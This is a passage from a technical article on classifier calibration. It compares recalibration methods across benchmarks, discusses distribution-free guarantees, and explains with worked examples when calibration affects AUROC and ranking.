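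| Temperature scaling | 0.0024 | 0.0014 | 0.028 | 0.007 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0023 | 0.0015 | 0.030 | 0.018 |
| Platt scaling on probabilities | 0.0016 | 0.0005 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| Histogram binning, equal counts | −0.0044 | −0.0030 | 0.026 | 0.024 |

On the classical tabular models, the gains are tiny and the choice of method hardly matters. The 95% interval for the gain from quadratic scaling runs from slightly below zero to 0.0075, and the original scores beat a randomly chosen method about half the time. On the newer tabular models, the top methods are more consistent, with win rates above 0.7. The gains on images are roughly ten times as large, though the 13 image experiments cover only three datasets.

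Histogram binning with equal counts (bottom row) improves ECE more than any other method on the classical models but has the worst effect on the Brier score, so the choice of criterion matters. The method gives every case in a bin the same probability, which suits ECE because ECE is also computed from bins, but it discards differences between the cases. Isotonic regression also creates ties. Its centred variant mostly avoids them and improves the Brier score on these models by 0.0030, compared with 0.0023 for standard isotonic regression.

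### More than two classes

Structured matrix scaling has the best average win rate. Structured vector scaling, which adds similar data-dependent penalties to vector scaling, ranks second, and vector scaling itself ranks third. On image classifiers, structured matrix scaling improves the Brier score by 0.052 and raises accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. On the newer tabular models, no method improves the Brier score by more than 0.0003 on average, so skipping recalibration is reasonable for these models.

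Spline calibration, applied to each class against the rest, is the best of the methods that treat classes separately. It beats structured matrix scaling on most tabular datasets with three classes, but loses its advantage as the number of classes grows.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, structured matrix scaling would need about a million parameters, so Berta and colleagues left it out. Ensemble temperature scaling, which mixes the temperature-scaled probabilities with the original ones and with equal probabilities for all classes, performed best. Histogram binning with equal-count bins lowered ECE by 0.028 but also lowered accuracy by 74 percentage points.

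The bin sizes help explain this collapse. With ten bins per class, the top bin holds a tenth of the labelled cases. If each class accounts for 0.1% of the cases, at most 1% of the cases in its top bin can belong to it, so no class can get a probability above 0.01 before the final division by the sum. A photograph falls into the top bin of 100 classes on average, and binning gives those classes almost the same probability. The resulting classifier is nearly always wrong, but its confidence is also very low, so its ECE is low.

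CalArena doesn't include language models, so its rankings may not apply to the hallucination judges described earlier. It also runs every method with fixed settings, and some might do better with tuning.

### A second study with a different winner

Manokhin and Grønhaug compared five methods on 21 classifiers, using the same 30 two-class datasets as CalArena's experiments on newer tabular models. Venn–Abers lowered log loss the most, by an average of 14.2%, followed by beta calibration (13.7%) and Platt scaling (9.8%). Isotonic regression slightly increased log loss, and Pearsonify, a software package that builds intervals around probabilities, greatly increased it.

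These averages can be a poor guide to how a method will affect a single classifier. Platt scaling improved log loss in only 49.8% of runs, so its average reflects large gains in some of them. Beta calibration improved log loss most often, in 67.1% of runs compared with 63.2% for Venn–Abers, but Venn–Abers had fewer very bad results.

The effect also varied greatly between classifiers. Recalibration generally helped linear discriminant analysis, a classical method, but usually harmed CatBoost, a form of boosted trees. Two other strong models, the Explainable Boosting Machine and TabICL, a pretrained network for tables, also had better average ranks on log loss without recalibration. However, beta calibration improved the rank of TabPFN, another pretrained network for tables.

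The confound mentioned earlier applies to these results, because each recalibrated classifier was trained on fewer cases than the original. Beta calibration and Platt scaling normally keep the order of cases, so neither should change AUROC. But AUROC changed with both, and with every method it fell more often than it rose, most likely because of the smaller training set.

CalArena avoids this confound by comparing the same trained classifier before and after recalibration. On average, the better methods slightly improved newer tabular models, including TabICL, so some of the harm to strong models in Manokhin and Grønhaug's study probably came from the lost training data. CalArena's results are more relevant to someone who already has a validation set, while the harm that Manokhin and Grønhaug measured matters more to someone who would have to take labels away from training.

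#### Why the rankings differ

Most of the disagreement about Venn–Abers comes from the choice of loss. It ranks in the middle on CalArena's tabular data by the Brier score, but it does better on log loss because it avoids probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. On log loss, its average improvement is larger than beta calibration's in two of CalArena's three two-class benchmarks. The choice of loss also matters for isotonic regression, which improves the Brier score in both studies but worsens log loss on tabular data in both. The studies also used different mixes of classifiers. Manokhin and Grønhaug included naive Bayes and nearest neighbours, whose initial log loss was so poor that it left plenty of room for improvement.

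The disagreement about Platt scaling may be mainly due to the name being used for different methods. Manokhin and Grønhaug's formula uses the classifier's raw score and doesn't convert probabilities to logits. That version also does badly in CalArena, where it improves log loss on the newer tabular models by 0.0074, compared with 0.0139 for Platt scaling on logits.

For two classes, beta calibration and Platt scaling on logits are sensible first choices. Venn–Abers is attractive if rare, very confident mistakes are the main concern, although it more than doubled prediction time in Manokhin and Grønhaug's tests. The differences between these methods are uncertain, because Manokhin and Grønhaug ran no significance tests and CalArena's intervals for the average gains on tabular data are wide.

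### Too few labelled cases

A recalibration map picks up noise from the labelled cases used to fit it, and this noise can add more error than the original miscalibration did. Suppose we recalibrate the overconfident scores of example A by counting the positives among ten labelled people in each group. As calculated earlier, sampling noise then adds an average squared error of 0.0175, which is more than the original calibration error of 0.014. The Brier score on new cases therefore rises from 0.189 to about 0.193. This method helps only with at least 13 people per group. With 100 per group, the Brier score falls to 0.177, close to the ideal 0.175.

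Recalibration methods with more parameters fit more noise. When the chosen family of maps includes the right one and there are many labelled cases, each freely fitted parameter adds about 1/(2n) to the expected log loss, where n is the number of cases. With 1,000 cases, temperature scaling adds about 0.0005, and matrix scaling for ten classes adds about 0.05. With 100 classes, matrix scaling has ten times as many parameters as there are cases, so the approximation is no longer useful.

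On CalArena's image classifiers, plain matrix scaling worsened the Brier score by 0.10 and log loss by 7.6. Structured matrix scaling was the best method in the same experiments, even though it fits a matrix of the same size. Performance depends on how strongly the method regularizes its parameters when there isn't enough data to estimate them.

Restrictions also help general-purpose learners. Boosted trees can recalibrate scores, since predicting a label from a score is an ordinary classification problem, but they mostly did worse than the specialised methods. Berta and colleagues improved CatBoost's results on the classical tabular models by making its trees shallower or by requiring it to keep the order of the scores, and doing both worked best.

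### Lost information

Merging scores can worsen a ranking even when the merged score is perfectly calibrated. If we give groups 3 and 4 of example A, with ten people each, a common score of 0.25, the score no longer distinguishes the two groups. The original scores correctly order the 3 × 8 = 24 pairs with a positive from group 3 and a negative from group 4, and wrongly order the 2 × 7 = 14 pairs with a positive from group 4 and a negative from group 3. After the merger, all 38 pairs are tied and count one half each, so they contribute 19 instead of 24. The AUROC falls from 320/400 = 0.80 to 315/400 = 0.7875.

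Isotonic regression merges groups 3 and 4 whenever group 4 happens to have at least as large a share of positives as group 3 in the labelled data. This happens about 40% of the time with ten labelled people per group and about 6% of the time with 100. Small calibration sets therefore cause ties as well as inaccurate probabilities.

The harm is often slight. Isotonic regression reduced AUROC by less than 1% on average in Manokhin and Grønhaug's study, and part of that drop may come from the smaller training set. Ties matter more when someone must choose a fixed number of cases. If a reviewer has time for only 25 of the 40 people in example A, the reviewer can use the original scores to select groups 1 and 2 and half of group 3. With the merged scores, the reviewer has to fill the last five places at random from groups 3 and 4.

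### What one can guarantee

A good average result on benchmarks is no promise about the next classifier. For histogram binning, though, it's possible to prove how accurate the new probabilities will be, whatever the distribution of the data. Let n be the number of labelled cases and B the number of equal-count bins. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, every bin's probability is within

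ε = √( ln(2B/α) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) )

of the true share of positives in that bin. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The proof needs labelled cases that are independent draws from the same population as the new ones. It covers a version of the method that leaves out the few cases lying on the boundaries between bins. For α = 0.1, the largest errors are:

| Labelled cases | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
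|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 20,000 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Halving the error takes about four times as many cases. Using fewer bins also lowers it, but the classifier then distinguishes fewer levels of risk. With a single bin, which gives everyone the same score, 150 cases are enough for an error of 0.1.

These figures allow for the worst possible data. A weaker guarantee, that the error will be at most 0.1 for 90% of new cases, provably holds with ten bins and 1,500 labelled cases. When Gupta and Ramdas tested it on credit card default data, 500 labelled cases were enough.

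The weaker guarantee can hold even when scores are inaccurate where accuracy matters most. Gupta and Ramdas give an example in which 90% of cases score 0.2, but 30% of those are positive. The other 10% score 0.8, but 60% of those are positive. The guarantee holds because the error is at most 0.1 for 90% of cases. But anyone who acts only on high scores will be relying on scores that are 0.2 too high.

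#### Why smooth maps have no such guarantee

In *Distribution-free binary classification*, Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) prove that temperature scaling, Platt scaling and beta calibration can't have a useful guarantee that holds under every possible distribution, however many labelled cases there are. A guarantee that such a method is accurate for 90% of cases would have to allow an error of at least 0.2.

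Suppose a classifier gives every case a slightly different score. In one population, each case has a 0.5 chance of being positive. In another, every exact score is either always positive or always negative, but the two kinds are so finely mixed that half the cases in any small range are positive. No one can tell these populations apart from a sample in which no score repeats. Platt scaling keeps different scores different, so each output must match the positive rate at its own score. Outputs near 0.5 are nearly calibrated in the first population but off by about 0.5 at every score in the second. A single bin covering the whole range gives every case a score of 0.5, which is calibrated in both.

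The second population is rare in practice. True probabilities tend to vary fairly smoothly with real scores, which is why the smooth maps can do so well in CalArena without a guarantee. The theorem limits what can be guaranteed without assumptions, but it is little help in predicting which method will work better on ordinary data.

Binning can make a guarantee about calibration error possible, but it can also worsen the Brier score. One method from *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* fits Platt scaling and then sorts the results into bins, so that its calibration error is easier to verify. On CalArena's newer tabular models, it improved ECE the most but worsened the Brier score by 0.0025. Platt scaling on logits without the bins improved the Brier score by the same amount.

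### Subgroups and unequal costs

Even with a strict calibration guarantee for every bin, scores for people within a bin can be wrong. For example, the women and men of group 2 all score 0.6, although the true chance is 0.8 for the women and 0.4 for the men. More labelled cases would only confirm that 0.6 is right for the group as a whole.

Fitting a separate map for each subgroup solves this problem if each has enough data. By Gupta and Ramdas's bound, ten-bin histogram binning needs 2,900 labelled cases to keep the calibration error in every bin within 0.1 with 90% probability. Eight subgroups, such as the combinations of two sexes, two age bands and two hospitals, would need 8 × 2,900 = 23,200 cases for the same guarantee in each, and more if some subgroups are rare. *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions*, a 2024 post on a statistics blog, asks how realistic it is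 to expect calibration over many intersecting groups. Given these sample sizes, it probably often isn't realistic.

How cases are grouped also determines which errors a calibration measure can detect. *On the Richness of Calibration* (Höltgen and Williamson, 2023) shows that, with suitable groupings, overall calibration measures can express fairness to subgroups or even to individuals.

Another objection is that the usual methods treat scores that are too high and too low as equally bad. *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* (Yang and Bi, 2025) gives a hypothetical cancer test with an ECE of 0.0675. If underestimating a risk is weighted five times as heavily as overestimating it by the same amount, the weighted error is 0.1275. More than half of that error comes from a single bin that contains a tenth of the patients and has predictions that are too low.

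Yang and Bi propose fitting temperature or Platt scaling to minimise this weighted error, as well as a new method, MetaCal. MetaCal trains many versions of a classifier on resampled data and uses the range of probabilities they give each case. With costs of five to one, its target is a value higher than about five-sixths of those probabilities. All three methods generally reduced the weighted error on public datasets.

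A drawback of MetaCal is that it deliberately raises scores when the true probability is uncertain. That makes sense if people react directly to the number, as a patient might when deciding whether to have more tests. If the score feeds into a decision with known costs, it is simpler to use ordinary calibration and account for the costs in the threshold. Using MetaCal in that case may count the same costs twice, and the scores will no longer sum to the number of positives.

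### When the population changes

All these results assume that new cases come from the same population as the labelled ones. Manokhin and Grønhaug excluded changing data and CalArena doesn't test for it, so neither study shows how quickly a calibration map goes out of date. Calibration can also differ between places, as the heart disease model's poor results in Innsbruck show.

A map can become wrong even if no individual's chance of being positive changes. Suppose group 2 was half women and half men when we fitted the map, but three-quarters of the new cases with this score are women. The share of positives is now 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7, so the map's output of 0.6 is too low.

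This kind of change, a covariate shift, has a remedy that doesn't require new labels. One weights each old case by how much more common its features are in the new population than in the old one. Women here go from 50% to 75%, a weight of 1.5, and men from 50% to 25%, a weight of 0.5. If the old labelled data contain five women with 4 positives and five men with 2 positives, the weighted share is

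(1.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2) / (1.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5) = 7/10

which is correct. Gupta and colleagues prove that histogram binning with such weights keeps a distribution-free guarantee if the weights are known and bounded. The price is a larger possible error. Their bound grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest weights that can occur, so a ratio of 3, as in this example, makes it nine times as large. In practice, one usually has to estimate the weights from unlabelled cases. The method then still works with enough data, provided that the estimates approach the true weights, which requires assumptions about the two populations.

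Weighting can't help if the relationship between features and labels has changed. If a new treatment lowers the women's true chance from 0.8 to 0.5, the share of positives in the new population is 0.475. Weighting the old labels still gives an estimate of 0.7, and you couldn't detect the error from the unlabelled data.

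## When does ranking quality depend on calibration?

Recalibration can remove nearly all of a classifier's calibration error without changing its AUROC. A strictly increasing map preserves the order of the two scores in every pair, including ties, so each pair contributes the same amount to AUROC as before. This holds for any data, as it did for the distorted versions of example A.

A high AUROC is therefore no evidence of calibration. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compares eight models that decide when an assistant should offer a hint. It measures ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which also depends only on the order of the scores. The model with the largest area, 0.890, had the worst ECE of the eight, 0.304. The best-calibrated model had an ECE of 0.043 and a smaller area, 0.842.

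### The best possible order

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and if the cases' labels are independent, no order has a higher expected AUROC than the one given by the true probabilities. To prove this, suppose case i has a higher true probability than case j, but a ranking puts j directly above i. Swapping them leaves the order of every other pair unchanged, so it changes AUROC only if exactly one of i and j turns out positive.

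Suppose the remaining cases include a positives and b negatives. If exactly one of i and j is positive, there are (a + 1)(b + 1) pairs in total, and the swap changes one of them. It corrects that pair with probability pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) and spoils it with probability pⱼ(1 − pᵢ). The difference between these probabilities is pᵢ − pⱼ, so the expected gain in AUROC is

(pᵢ − pⱼ) / ((a + 1)(b + 1))

which is positive for every a and b. Repeating such swaps eventually sorts the cases by true probability, and every swap raises the expected AUROC. (Separating two tied cases in the right direction gains half as much.)

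Elor and Averbuch-Elor note that this covers the usual situation in machine learning, where cases are independent draws from a population. In their experiments, CatBoost had the highest average AUROC, which they attribute to its better probabilities, as measured by log loss. However, balancing the training data improved AUROC for the weaker classifiers, such as single decision trees and support vector machines, even though it worsened overall log loss. It didn't improve AUROC for CatBoost or XGBoost, the two strongest classifiers.

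A converse also holds. Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss*, prove that a classifier that ranks as well as possible and is also calibrated must give every case its true probability. The best ranking score is a strictly increasing function of the true probability, so all cases with the same score have the same true probability. Calibration then forces the score to equal it. Neither property is enough alone: a constant score of 0.5 in example A is calibrated, and the overconfident scores rank as well as possible. ("True" here means the probability given the features the classifier can use.)

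### When the labels depend on each other

When the cases' outcomes are not independent, ranking cases by their true probabilities can give a lower expected AUROC than another order. *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (Byrne, 2015) gives an example with four cases and three possible outcomes: cases 1 and 2 are both positive, only case 3 is, or only case 4 is. The four cases' true probabilities of being positive are 1/2, 1/2, 7/16 and 1/16, so the truthful order ties cases 1 and 2 at the top, followed by 3 and then 4. Moving case 3 to the top gives a higher expected AUROC.

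| Positive cases | Probability | AUROC, truthful order | AUROC, case 3 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 7/16 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected AUROC | | 31/48 | 33/48 |

The reason is that AUROC divides by the number of positive-negative pairs. When cases 1 and 2 are positive, there are 2 × 2 = 4 pairs, and each counts for 1/4. When case 3 is the only positive, there are three pairs, and each counts for 1/3. Multiplying by the probability of each outcome, ranking case 1 above case 3 adds 1/2 × 1/4 = 6/48 to the expected AUROC, while the reverse adds 7/16 × 1/3 = 7/48.

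Prati and Johari prove that with two or three cases, ranking by true probability is always best, however the labels depend on each other. This is because the number of pairs with different labels is fixed whenever both labels are present, at one pair for two cases and two pairs for three. They also show that for any number of cases from four upwards, a different order is better under some joint distribution of the labels, even if all the true probabilities differ.

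Byrne also proves that the problem disappears if the number of positives is fixed in advance, as in a Kaggle competition whose entrants predicted 8,960 outcomes and knew that exactly half were positive. The problem also disappears if the metric counts correctly ordered pairs without dividing by the total number of positive-negative pairs.

Byrne calls the example "rather contrived", but argues that full independence is also an unrealistic description of a forecaster's uncertainty, since a forecaster who learned some outcomes would then learn nothing about the rest. In a large test set whose share of positives hardly varies, the number of pairs is nearly constant, so the effect should be small.

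### Scores in the wrong order

The most direct way for miscalibration to harm a ranking is for the chance of being positive to fall as the score rises. Suppose a classifier gives group 3 of example A a score of 0.5 and group 2 a score of 0.4:

| Group | Score | Positives | Negatives | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 7 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |

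The classifier now orders 12 pairs between groups 2 and 3 correctly and 42 wrongly, compared with 42 correctly and 12 wrongly before. This lowers the total from 320 to 290 out of 400, and AUROC from 0.80 to 0.725.

This kind of error shows up as a dent in the ROC curve. Each group adds a straight segment, as wide as the group's share of all negatives and as high as its share of all positives. When there are as many positives as negatives, a segment's slope equals the group's odds of being positive. Here the slopes are 9, 0.43, 1.5 and 0.25, so the dent is where the slope rises from 0.43 to 1.5. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) proves that an ROC curve has no dents if and only if the chance of being positive never falls as the score rises.

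The ROC convex hull bridges each dent in the curve with a straight line. In this example, the line runs from the point after group 1 (false-alarm rate 0.05, recall 0.45) to the point after group 2 (0.6, 0.9). A classifier can reach any point on the line by choosing at random between the thresholds at its two ends, as Pic, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves*. The area under the hull is 305/400 = 0.7625.

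Isotonic regression gives the same result without randomness. Fitted to these 40 cases, it merges groups 2 and 3 at a score of 9/20 = 0.45. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that the ROC curve of the recalibrated scores is always the convex hull of the original curve. A non-monotonic recalibration map can raise AUROC further. For example, changing 0.5 to 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.6 restores the full AUROC of 0.80.

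Many dents in ROC curves from real data are just noise. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that such curves almost always have some. They recommend comparing forecasts by the hulls of their curves, and quote critics who call using a score with a dented curve "unethical when applied to medical decisions". But on the labels used to fit it, the hull can't have a smaller area than the original curve, so a larger area there isn't evidence of a better ranking on new cases. Anyone who claims that recalibration improved a ranking should therefore check it on labels that weren't used in the fit.

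### Scores from several sources

An increasing distortion is harmless only if it is the same for every case. Suppose two hospitals each have 40 patients who follow example A, but the second hospital's software multiplies all the odds by 10. AUROC is 0.80 within each hospital. If we pool the patients, the pairs divide as follows, counting ties as half:

| Pairs | Number | Correctly ordered | Share |
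|---|---|---|---|
| Both patients from the same hospital | 800 | 640 | 0.80 |
| Positive from the second, negative from the first | 400 | 395 | 0.99 |
| Positive from the first, negative from the second | 400 | 135 | 0.34 |
| All | 1,600 | 1,170 | 0.73 |

The inflated scores rank the second hospital's positives above more of the first hospital's negatives, but they also rank its negatives above most of the first hospital's positives. The second effect is larger, so the pooled AUROC falls to 0.73. Applying the same increasing function to all 80 scores cannot change that value, but dividing only the second hospital's odds by 10 restores it to 0.80.

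The same problem can arise within a single dataset. Cross-validation often produces scores from several fitted models, and these scores may be on different scales. *When Does Exercise-Specific Joint Selection Help?* (2026), a study of classifiers that spot incorrectly performed exercises, compares a pooled AUROC with an average of AUROCs computed separately for each person. The average doesn't need a common scale across people, but it can include only people with both correct and incorrect repetitions, which was true of 51 of the 60 combinations of person and exercise.

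A pooled AUROC can also overstate how well a score ranks patients within each hospital. For example, two hospitals of equal size might have 80% and 20% positive patients, and a score might give each patient their hospital's base rate. The score is perfectly calibrated and its pooled AUROC is 0.80, but its AUROC within each hospital is 0.50. For medical studies with several centres, *Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct Maximization and Penalization* (2019) recommends measuring performance within each centre and then averaging the results. That makes sense if doctors only compare patients in their own hospital. If both hospitals send patients to one waiting list, the pooled figure is the relevant one, and differences in calibration between the hospitals matter.

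Averaging whole curves can also mislead. Pic and colleagues compared three weather forecasts at two locations. The forecasts' precision-recall curves had the same order at both locations and did not cross. But two existing methods of combining the locations produced curves that crossed, wrongly suggesting that the best forecast depends on the user's preferences. Pic and colleagues propose two methods that preserve the order.

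Calibration maps that take the source as an extra input can improve a pooled ranking. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) describes a recalibration step for job search that estimates a separate click probability for each of 25 positions on the page. This raised the AUROC for clicks from 0.670 to 0.710. Part of that gain may come from predicting that people click more on results near the top, which wouldn't improve the order of jobs within a search.

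### Comparing classes

Calibration can also change the order when people rank predictions by confidence, even with only two classes. In the earlier example, ten cases score 0.8, of which 9 are positive, and ten score 0.2, of which 3 are positive. The classifier's confidence in its predicted class is 0.8 for all twenty, so a reviewer looking for mistakes can't use confidence to decide which cases to check first.

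Recalibration changes 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.3. This map is strictly increasing, so the AUROC for separating positives from negatives stays the same. But confidence is now 0.9 for the predicted positives and 0.7 for the predicted negatives. The reviewer can therefore start with the predicted negatives, which contain three of the four errors. The AUROC for separating correct predictions from incorrect ones rises from 0.50 to 42/64 = 0.66.

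In *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026), temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.183 to 0.013 on a dataset of product searches, but the average error rate when accepting decisions in order of confidence stayed at 0.385. A method that fits a separate increasing map for each predicted label lowered that error rate to 0.331, so the ranking could still be improved considerably even when ECE was very low.

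Pooling classes into one AUROC, like pooling hospitals, can lower the result when their scores are on different scales. Prati and Johari simulated five classes and applied a different increasing function to each class's scores. The pooled AUROC was on average 0.072 lower than a weighted average of the five per-class AUROCs. When all classes shared a scale, the median difference was 0.002.

### Probability times value

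An advertising platform may rank ads by the probability of a click times what the advertiser pays per click. Triage staff might rank patients by the probability that they have a condition times the benefit of treating it. Distorting the probabilities can reverse such a ranking even if it preserves the order of the probabilities.

In example A, the true chances of groups 2 and 3 are 0.6 and 0.3. Suppose treatment would do three times as much good for a positive patient in group 3 as for one in group 2. Then group 3 should come first, with an expected benefit of 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 compared with 0.6. The overconfident scores give 3 × 0.155 = 0.47 for group 3 and 0.69 for group 2, so group 2 wrongly comes first. The ratio of group 2's score to group 3's is 2 for the true chances but 4.5 for the overconfident scores, and the order is wrong whenever the ratio of benefits lies between these two numbers.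 For the underconfident scores the ratio is 1.4, so the order is wrong when treatment does between 1.4 and 2 times as much good in group 3. Multiplying every score by the same constant doesn't change the order, so this use needs accurate ratios but not full calibration.

In *Lost in the Funnel*, Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied a score of this kind at Microsoft Ads. The score estimates whether an ad is relevant to a search, and the system uses it for a quality threshold and in the auction that ranks ads. It was well calibrated where the model produced it, with an ECE of 0.016 in one region and 0.019 in another. Just before the auction, after filters had removed some of the ads, ECE had risen to 0.078 and 0.081, although the model had not changed.

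A calibrated score would have stayed calibrated if the ads had been filtered on the score alone. These filters used other information, and among ads with similar scores, the ones they kept were less relevant than the ones they removed, so the scores of the remaining ads were too high. Likewise, in the earlier example where women and men all score 0.6, removing most of the women would leave the score too high for the people who remained.

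Somani and colleagues fitted an isotonic map on about 500,000 labelled ads that had survived the filters. In a 20-day randomised test, the map reduced pre-auction ECE by 60% in one region and 71% in the other. The share of searches with ads fell by 3.1% and 9.2%, the click rate rose by 1.0% and 2.0%, and revenue didn't change significantly. They attribute the fall in searches with ads mainly to the threshold removing irrelevant ads that had previously got through with inflated scores. The test didn't separately measure how much the order of the remaining ads improved.

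### Which training losses give the best order?

AUROC is hard to maximise directly in training because it changes in jumps, when two scores swap places. One solution is to minimise a loss computed on each case separately, such as log loss. Log loss is lowest when the scores are the true probabilities, and ranking cases by those probabilities gives the best AUROC. Minimising log loss therefore leads to the best AUROC if the data are unlimited and the model is flexible enough.

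Another solution is to train on pairs, replacing the jump with a loss that depends on the gap between the positive's score and the negative's. Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, prove that this leads to the best AUROC in the limit if the loss is convex and differentiable, never rises with the gap, and is falling where the gap is zero. The logistic loss log(1 + exp(−gap)), the exponential loss and the squared hinge loss all meet these conditions. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − gap), does not, because it has a corner at a gap of 1.

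A small example shows the harm. Take three equally large groups with true chances of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.55. For scores f, the training loss, up to constants, is the sum over ordered pairs of different groups of

pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) × max(0, 1 − (fᵢ − fⱼ))

For any two groups alone, the loss is lowest when their scores differ by exactly 1. Gao and Zhou point out that three groups can't all be 1 apart. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 give a loss of 1.39, and scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 give 1.285. The minimum is 1.26, at scores of 0, 1 and 1, which tie the two upper groups and give an AUROC of 0.556 instead of 0.567.

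The conflict between pairs doesn't by itself prevent the best ranking, since the squared hinge loss has it too. The hinge loss ties the two upper groups because its corner holds both exactly 1 above the lowest. With a smooth loss, moving two tied groups slightly apart in the right direction always lowers the total, so such a tie can't be optimal. But a loss doesn't have to be smooth to rank well. In *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning*, Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2021) list the ramp loss, which has corners but isn't convex, among the losses that lead to the best AUROC. They also note that hinge loss is adequate for deciding which class is more likely, so a loss can be suitable for decisions but unsuitable for ranking.

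#### Training for both

Pairwise losses depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves the loss unchanged. With pairwise logistic loss, the ideal difference between two cases' scores is the difference between their true logits. The ideal scores are therefore the true logits plus an unknown constant, which recalibration could remove by fitting a single intercept.

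Because real models have limited data and flexibility, the model that ranks best may not give the best probabilities. Menon and colleagues therefore suggest training with a ranking loss first and then applying isotonic regression. *MLPlatt* (2026) takes a similar two-step approach to click prediction, using a map that preserves the ranker's order and also uses context.

The alternative is to add a ranking loss to log loss during training. *Hierarchical Group-wise Ranking Framework for Recommendation Models* (2025) traces this approach to Twitter, which used it for its timeline, and describes several later attempts to make the two losses compatible. In *CaliCausalRank*, Xing, Wang and Wang (2026) make calibration part of the training objective because the scale of ad scores can vary between segments of traffic. On two public advertising datasets, their system's AUROC was 1.1% higher than that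 of the best competing method, and its calibration error was 31.6% lower. The system also corrects for ad position and changes how it balances several business goals, so we can't credit all of these gains to calibration.

Training a classifier to rank and then calibrating its scores is easier to check than training for both at once, because a strictly increasing calibration map can't change the ranking. Joint training is more attractive when items from different segments have to be ranked together, since no single map can correct scores that are miscalibrated differently in each segment.

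### Whose performance does AUROC describe?

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that AUROC describes an ideally recalibrated version of a model rather than the model in use. They support this by relating AUROC to accuracy at different base rates. For a calibrated classifier in a population with equally many positives and negatives, AUROC is the average of one accuracy per case. For a case with score t, this is the accuracy the classifier would have at a threshold of 0.5 in a population with a base rate of 1 − t, after correcting all the scores for that base rate.

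The four scores of example A correspond to base rates of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8. At 0.4, for instance, the correction multiplies all odds by 2/3. Groups 1 and 2 then reach the threshold, and the classifier is right about three-quarters of both positives and negatives. The last column repeats the calculation for the hospital that multiplies its odds by 10, at the same four base rates:

| Base rate | Accuracy, calibrated scores | Accuracy, odds multiplied by 10 |
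|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Both versions have an AUROC of 0.80, but only the calibrated one achieves an average accuracy of 0.80.

However, ideal recalibration leaves AUROC unchanged only if the chance of being positive rises with the score. For the classifier that reversed groups 2 and 3, it would raise AUROC from 0.725 to 0.80.

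Flores and colleagues also object that the base rates in this average come from the model's own scores, so the average covers different conditions for different models. This is a good reason not to treat AUROC as a measure of decision quality. It doesn't affect the simpler interpretation of AUROC as the chance that a random positive outranks a random negative, because that interpretation is the same for every model.

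Flores and colleagues illustrate the problem using a public set of patient records and the predictions of in-hospital death made by APACHE IV, a severity score for intensive care. AUROC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, but the predictions were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and had almost no calibration error for Caucasian patients. They caution that the sample is too small to generalise from, since only about 10% of the patients were African American and about 10% of patients died.

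## How is an expected AUROC computed, and how does miscalibration distort it?

Distorting the scores does not change an AUROC measured on labelled data if the cases stay in the same order. It can still change an expected AUROC, which is computed without labels, because the scores are used both to order the cases and to replace the missing labels. The distortion can make them poor substitutes for those labels.

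### Weighting the pairs

Suppose the labels were independent draws from the scores, and write pᵢ for the score of case i. The chance that case i is positive and case j is negative would then be pᵢ(1 − pⱼ). Measured AUROC averages over pairs of one positive and one negative. Expected AUROC averages over all ordered pairs, with these chances as weights:

expected AUROC = [sum over i and j of pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) × w(i, j)] / [sum over i and j of pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)]

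Here w(i, j) is 1 if case i scores above case j, one half if they tie, and 0 otherwise. The denominator equals the sum of the scores times the sum of (1 − score).

The four groups in example A are the same size, so the calculation needs only one case per group. With the original scores, group 1 contributes 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.8 + half of 0.1) = 1.755. The other groups contribute 1.02, 0.345 and 0.08, for a total of 3.2. The denominator is 2 × 2 = 4, so the expected AUROC is 0.80, the same as the measured AUROC.

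With the overconfident scores, group 1 contributes 0.988 × (0.308 + 0.845 + 0.941 + half of 0.012) = 2.07. Dividing the total, 3.66, by the denominator, 3.99, gives an expected AUROC of 0.92.

| Scores | Expected AUROC | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Overconfident | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Underconfident | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Shifted upward | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The original scores give the correct expected AUROC because, among people with the same score, the scores add up to the actual number of positives. Ordinary calibration is enough for this. The hidden difference between the women and men in group 2 doesn't affect the result, since they all tie at 0.6.

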